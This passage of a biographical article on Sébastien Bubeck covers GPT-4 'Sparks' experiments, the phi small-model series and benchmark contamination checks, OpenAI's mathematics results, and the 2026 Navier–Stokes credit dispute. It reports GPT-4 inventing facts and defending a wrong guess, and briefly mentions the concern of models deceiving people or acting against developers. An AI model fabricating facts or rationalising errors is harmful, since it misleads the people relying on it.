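Lee tried a puzzle about what people know. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and while he is away Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 answered that John would expect to find the cat in the basket, while Mark would expect to find it in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the containers would think nothing. Psychologists have long used similar puzzles with children, so this success is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could handle something new than the unicorn was.

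### Failures and risks

The clearest failures involved planning. In one of Bubeck's examples, GPT-4 was given 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and had to change one digit to reach a different total, such as 591. Changing the 7 to an 8 works, but finding this means trying several changes before answering, and GPT-4 guessed instead. The wrong guess then became part of the text from which it predicted the next words, and it went on to justify the mistake.

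GPT-4 did better at ordinary arithmetic when prompted to write out the steps. It then correctly evaluated every tested expression of the form a × b + c × d when the numbers were between 1 and 40, and 90% when they were between 1 and 200. The steps give the model intermediate results to work from, but only if the task has an obvious order. The researchers also asked for a poem whose last line was the first line with its words reversed and still grammatical. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense in reverse. To choose a better opening, it would have had to consider the ending first. Bubeck and colleagues suggested that progress might require moving beyond next-word prediction.

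GPT-4 also made up facts. When asked about a McDonald's at the Seattle airport, it gave the location as gate C2, but the restaurant is at B3. A second session of GPT-4 could often catch made-up details in a summary by comparing it with the original text. Bubeck knew of no similar remedy for made-up facts about the wider world.

The section of *Sparks* on society discusses misinformation, bias, job losses and an "AI divide" between people with and without access to the technology. On the podcast, Bubeck also said he expected that models would need to run their own experiments to discover new facts, but that it was not hard to imagine what could go wrong if those experiments included running code or using the internet.

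In March 2023, he also described what he considered a clear limit of GPT-4, which was that it could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that limit in 2026 by proving the k-server conjecture.

### The argument over "sparks"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called *Sparks* a press release "masquerading as science". Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was solving new tasks or ones that had appeared in its training data. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist, had pointed out to Marcus that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to the training data, so even new tests might soon be included. Outsiders also could not repeat the original tests, because those were run on a development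 version of GPT-4 and the public received only the finished one.

Because the training data was secret, the team invented new tasks to test the model. Bubeck said that further experiments had convinced him the model drew the unicorn by itself. This answers the charge that the model simply copied, but it does not let anyone else check how closely the training data resembled the tasks, or how the model would do on a large sample of them.

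The other dispute was about the term AGI. Marcus asked whether a calculator or Siri might also be an early, incomplete AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, experts often understand the term differently, which makes such announcements hard to interpret. In an article on Columbia Engineering's website, Noah Smith of the University of Washington objected even to the term "machine intelligence" because it too easily applies a notion about people to machines.

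Bubeck and colleagues had tried to limit their claim, writing that progress toward AGI did not mean that GPT-4 was "perfect at what it does", could do nearly everything a person can, or had goals of its own. The Decoder, a news site, concluded that they were claiming only that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models. Bubeck accepted the label "lowercase" AGI. He thought GPT-4 would need memory from one session to the next and a way to learn new concepts easily before it could be called AGI in capital letters. He did not think it had to master every environment or act optimally, since people do neither.

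The authors interpreted the results differently. Eldan was at first certain that the model was bluffing, but he changed his mind after many mathematical conversations with it. Lee told This American Life that he was still unwilling to say it truly understood. Other researchers said on the program that a claim of intelligence would require many experiments that nobody had yet done, and one expected next-word prediction to level off soon.

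### Medicine

Lee's main interest was medicine. He gave GPT-4 the US medical licensing exam and other tests, and sent Gates and Bubeck a report of about 200 pages. Much of it went into *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023), which he wrote with Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, with some help from Bubeck. That year Lee, Bubeck and Joseph Petro also published *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* in the New England Journal of Medicine.

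In the 2025 conversation with Lee, Bubeck said that the licensing exam was a good test of people but that its questions were the wrong ones for testing an AI. He cited a study in which doctors diagnosed about 75% of a set of cases correctly, ChatGPT 90%, and doctors using ChatGPT only 80%. He concluded that how a system presents its advice matters as much as its intelligence.

### Textbooks in place of size

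While GPT-4 showed what a huge model could do, Bubeck's group was studying how small a capable model could be. Developers relied on scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as models and training runs grow but assume that the kind of data stays the same. Eldan and Li had trained very small networks on simple synthetic stories and obtained fluent English. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), co-authored by Bubeck, tried the same idea on computer code. The paper argued that much of the code online is poor training material, because it depends on other files, consists of routine settings or lacks explanation, and that a model should learn from something closer to a textbook.

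The researchers began with 35 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public Python code. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner. The researchers then trained a simpler program to predict these ratings and used it to filter the rest, leaving 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. To keep it from repeating the same few ideas, they varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook and the function names in the exercises.

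The resulting model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters. Its main training took less than four days on eight processors and covered about 51 billion tokens, or roughly eight passes through the data. It solved 50.6% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval on the first try, and 55.5% of those in a similar test, MBPP. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data, solved 33.6% and 52.7% on the same tests.

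Experiments with a smaller, 350-million-parameter version measured the effect of each part of the data. Trained on unfiltered code, it scored at most about 12% on HumanEval. Filtering the code raised this to 18%, adding the textbooks to 20%, and adding the exercises to 45%. The largest gain came from the exercises, which had the same format as the test. This led to the suspicion that GPT-3.5 had reproduced some of the test questions in them.

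Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They searched for shared 13-word sequences and found four matches, all false alarms. A separate team, without access to the exercises, wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Gunasekar and colleagues described phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, a much smaller gap than on HumanEval.

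They also removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model. In the strictest version, they deleted 354,000 of about 880,000 exercises, and phi-1 still scored 45.1%, while StarCoder scored 41.5% with a more helpful prompt. Phi-1's whole lead came from the 116 test problems that had a close match among the original exercises. Of the other 48, StarCoder solved 15 and the retrained phi-1 solved 13. Matching a model 12 times its size was still a striking result, and these checks make it unlikely that phi-1 had simply memorized answers. The checks give less support to the idea that phi-1 was better than StarCoder at unfamiliar problems.

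*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method to common-sense reasoning. Its model, phi-1.5, roughly matched models with 7 billion parameters on most tests. A version trained only on filtered web text, without synthetic data, beat existing models of its size, so careful data selection accounted for some of the gain. A 2.7-billion-parameter model, phi-2, followed later that year.

By 2024 the models were small enough, and good enough, to be useful on a phone. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) introduced phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. In compressed form it took up 1.8 gigabytes and ran on an iPhone 14 without a connection. Microsoft compared it with Mixtral, an open model with 45 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5:

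| Test | phi-3-mini | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.8% | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| GSM8k (grade-school math) | 82.5% | 64.7% | 78.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.0% | 82.2% | 85.8% |

Phi-3-mini scored low on TriviaQA because Microsoft chose to remove web pages with facts such as the result of a particular soccer match. A small model can store only a limited amount, and Microsoft wanted to leave room for reasoning. Better data had reduced the number of parameters a model needed, but phi-3-mini relied on large amounts of text, with a training run about 65 times as long as phi-1's. The same recipe helped less at 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft suspected that the larger model needed a different mixture of data.

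Outside researchers tested the suspicion of leaked questions more directly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 new problems as similar as possible to those in GSM8k. People found the new problems about as easy as the old ones. The phi models did worse on them in almost every size and release, a sign that their GSM8k scores were inflated. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2, a model with over 25 times as many parameters. Any leak therefore exaggerated the models' ability but did not account for most of it.

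For phi-4, Microsoft screened its training data more strictly for test questions and used the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions as a fresh test. Phi-4 beat much larger models on that test, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Researchers continue to refine the use of synthetic textbooks. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that these textbooks make better training data when their material follows the organization of a whole book.

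### Vice president

Microsoft promoted Bubeck to vice president at the start of 2024, but sources differ on his exact title. Tech.co's *OpenAI Poaches Leading Microsoft AI Expert in Coup for ChatGPT* gives both Vice President of GenAI Research and "VP AI and Distinguished Scientist". The Computer History Museum's profile, *Sébastien Bubeck*, matches the second, while the web page for the 2023 podcast has "Vice President, Microsoft GenAI". He helped launch phi-3-mini in April and left for OpenAI in October.

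## OpenAI: AI for mathematics and the Navier–Stokes dispute, from 2024

When Bubeck left Microsoft in October 2024, a company spokesperson said he would continue his work on AGI. Microsoft looked forward to "continuing our relationship through his work with OpenAI", according to The Verge's *A major Microsoft AI researcher is joining OpenAI* (2024).

His formal title at OpenAI has hardly changed. The Computer History Museum's 2025 profile lists him as "Member of Technical Staff", and the page for OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026), a panel filmed in August 2026, lists him as "Technical Staff". By September 2026 he was leading the company's math team, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Mark Sellke, who proved the law of robustness with him, works on the same team.

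### From literature searches to new theorems

At a workshop around the end of 2024, Bubeck debated whether scaling up language models would help resolve major open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's spring 2026 podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, he recalled that about 80% of the audience said no before the debate and about half said no afterward. He now thinks the question was badly framed, because later progress came from many research advances besides scale.

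In August 2025 he posted an example from his old field, convex optimization. A recent paper had studied whether each step of gradient descent reduces the function's value by no more than the step before. It proved that this holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is the function's greatest curvature, and can fail above 1.75/L, but it left the range in between open. Bubeck gave the paper to GPT-5 Pro, which produced a new proof that the property holds up to 1.5/L. He checked the proof, and it was correct, but a revised version of the paper had already settled the whole range by proving that the property holds up to 1.75/L.

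Ernest Ryu, then a professor at UCLA, used ChatGPT to make progress on a 42-year-old question about the convergence of Nesterov's accelerated method. He had already spent more than 40 hours on it without AI. His work with ChatGPT took 12 hours over three evenings, during which he corrected the model's mistakes and steered it toward approaches that looked new to him. Ryu later joined OpenAI and appeared with Bubeck on the podcast.

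Bubeck's team also tried problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists about a thousand of them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Bubeck posted about a problem listed as open whose answer GPT-5 had found in a paper from an unrelated field. Sellke then ran the model on the problems systematically, and it found solutions to ten.

Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. TechCrunch (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck acknowledged that the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

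Bubeck had posted about the ten solutions too, which led to a public argument with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On the podcast he said people had misunderstood him and he had meant more literature searches like the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* calls the post misleading. The searches were still useful. In the first case, the paper used different mathematical language and didn't mention Erdős, so it took some work to see that it answered the question. But people were arguing at the time about whether models could produce new mathematics, and the searches were not evidence that they could.

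In November 2025 Bubeck and 13 co-authors published a collection of experiments using GPT-5 in science, which included four new mathematical results. The co-authors included the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and four collaborators from Bubeck's Microsoft years, Coester, Eldan, Yin Tat Lee and Sellke. On the podcast, Bubeck described the theme as literal acceleration, meaning that a task that once took days now runs in the background.

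In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao of UCLA estimated that AI could solve 1% to 2% of open problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder. By spring, Bubeck counted more than ten Erdős problems with entirely new solutions by OpenAI's models, good enough for top combinatorics journals. Weil had made an equivalent claim in October 2025, when it was false. In May an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. Finding all ten results cost about $2,000 in tokens.

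### AGI and human control

Bubeck measures progress in what he calls "AGI time", meaning how long a model can imitate a person's thinking. On the podcast, he compared the models of 2024 to a high school student who thinks for a few minutes, and those of spring 2026 to a researcher who works for days or perhaps a week. He said that if the trend continued, models would be able to think for weeks at a time within a year. Within two years, they would be able to think for years at a time and do more or less everything that human researchers do. He added that nobody knew exactly how to get there.

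He considers mathematics a good test because everyone agrees on the question and, below research level, on whether an answer is right. A single error also invalidates a proof, so a model that reasons for a long time has to catch its own mistakes. He hopes this skill will carry over to biology and other sciences, just as schools teach mathematics partly to train logical thinking.

Bubeck has said little in public about the AI safety problem of models deceiving people or acting against their developers' wishes. He said on the podcast that the future could be very bright "as long as the human stays in control" and decides which problems matter, since an AI doesn't care about curing diseases. He warned that people could trust the systems too much and stop doing the hard work of understanding results for themselves. When the host mentioned people who thought the world would no longer need scientists,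 Bubeck called the idea terrible and said the world needed more scientists than ever.

### The Navier–Stokes result

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced its largest result so far. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal model, that the equations of fluid motion can break down. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them.

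For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, and an outside force f, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of the pressure, friction and outside forces on it. The last condition means that the fluid can't be compressed.

"Blow-up" means that the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In a simpler equation, a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at the rate y² equals 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, the term (u·∇)u, where the velocity acts on itself, could drive such growth, while viscosity smooths the motion. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth.

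The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any of them solves it. Versions A and B state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth without an outside force, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats like a grid of identical boxes. Versions C and D state that the motion can break down in these two settings when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

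The problem is still difficult when a force is allowed. A mathematician can choose a motion that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but normally that force blows up as well. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become infinite, and the force stays smooth only if they cancel almost perfectly. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. The fast region shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. For example, if the speed rises tenfold while the volume falls a thousandfold, the region's energy drops to a tenth.

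The approach goes back to Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a motion that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was rough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the missing step was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also credited Fan Zheng with the strategy and called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics.

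Most experts state the problem without an external force, and Scientific American reported that it was unclear whether the method could work without one. The proof therefore solves the problem as the Clay Institute stated it, but doesn't show whether a solution can blow up when no external force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI had been training the model only since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can run code, read stored web pages and send each other messages. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations without an outside force and found a blow-up there too. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler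 result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the best ideas between groups.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and work on the problem took 2.7 million messages. The group finished on September 5, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

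Bubeck's own part is hard to isolate because the paper's only listed author is "OPENAI", as a commentary on the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) points out. He presented the result to reporters and spoke for OpenAI in talks with two mathematicians working on the same equations. He later wrote that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. But the team gave the agents a good deal of direction by choosing which problems to pursue and which ideas to pass on.

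Tao saw a drawback in this way of working. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz quotes him comparing such systems to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym. Tao's concern is close to Bubeck's warning in the spring about a loss of understanding.

### The dispute over credit

The rumors concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In a statement posted late on September 7, Buckmaster said that their project was a personal collaboration and that they had no agreement with either employer. They had spent about a year extending the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the help of several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On August 15 they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth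 force, and verified it in Lean a week later.

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing rumors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. On September 3 Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge would soon post results. In a reply that Buckmaster quotes, the mathematician asked for details "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power, but did not mention that OpenAI's agents were already at work.

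On September 6, after OpenAI had checked its proof, Bubeck texted Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". He offered to share everything, including the prompts, and said that the academic accolades would go to the pair. OpenAI then believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes themselves. That afternoon Bubeck and a colleague spoke with Buckmaster twice. Bubeck later confirmed that a screenshot of the text message was genuine.

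Buckmaster says he first heard that the model had simply received the problem statement. He learned only later in the conversation that a whole team had worked on it, had started the model on easier problems and had used an "insane amount" of computing power. OpenAI made two proposals. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes a day later. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. Buckmaster writes that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author.

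Buckmaster turned down both proposals and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in this way. He writes that the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", followed by a remark that the speaker did not "have to be nice".

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck gave his account on X on September 8. He wrote that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of his own work. He said one idea had been for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He had also wanted to let the pair use the internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to give a competitor's employee access. He added that the two had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge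 as an independent academic.

According to Bubeck, the call turned hostile when Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Bubeck admitted asking why anyone would risk their career over the accusations, said he had retracted the remark immediately, and apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words". Altman wrote that Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity and generosity.

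The two accounts differ less on authorship than they first appear to. In both, Bubeck objected to Alpöge because of his employer. Buckmaster doesn't say which paper the objection concerned, but he describes a proposal for a paper about OpenAI's own result, which fits Bubeck's denial. OpenAI's published description, in which its researchers redirected agents and passed ideas between groups, supports Buckmaster on human input.

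It remains unclear whether OpenAI used Buckmaster and Alpöge's data. They had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and, he writes, got no answer. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

At a press briefing on September 8, Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem, TNW reported. Neither statement rules out an effect through training. OpenAI wrote that this was unlikely but "we cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Whether their data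 could have been used depends partly on which kind of account they had, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and lets people with personal accounts opt out.

The word "forced" made Buckmaster suspicious because almost nobody else he knew was trying that route. OpenAI's proof for the Euler equations differs from the pair's and needs no force, but its method for Navier–Stokes is similar to theirs. The similarity does not prove there was a leak, because OpenAI had assigned all four versions of the problem, the agents could read stored web pages, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their approach. OpenAI credits the pair with proving the forced Euler result first, claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself, and does not intend to claim the prize money.

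### The October release

On September 14, Leo Torres's newsletter (2026, *No. 025*) reported that 25 Fields medalists had signed a declaration against AI companies' focus on benchmarks, which they called "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics. OpenAI was consulting an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It drew on the group's public recommendations for its next release, on October 6, according to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In the announcement, OpenAI sets out procedures for revising and citing the papers and promises money for workshops on major AI results. It names no individual researchers, so the only recorded part Bubeck had in the release is his leadership of the math team.

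*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the model had tried. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Stephanie Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* puts the number of papers at 722.

Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Outsiders can see little of how the model worked, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of its reasoning for only ten results. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, compared with the millions of dollars that OpenAI had spent on Navier–Stokes a month earlier.
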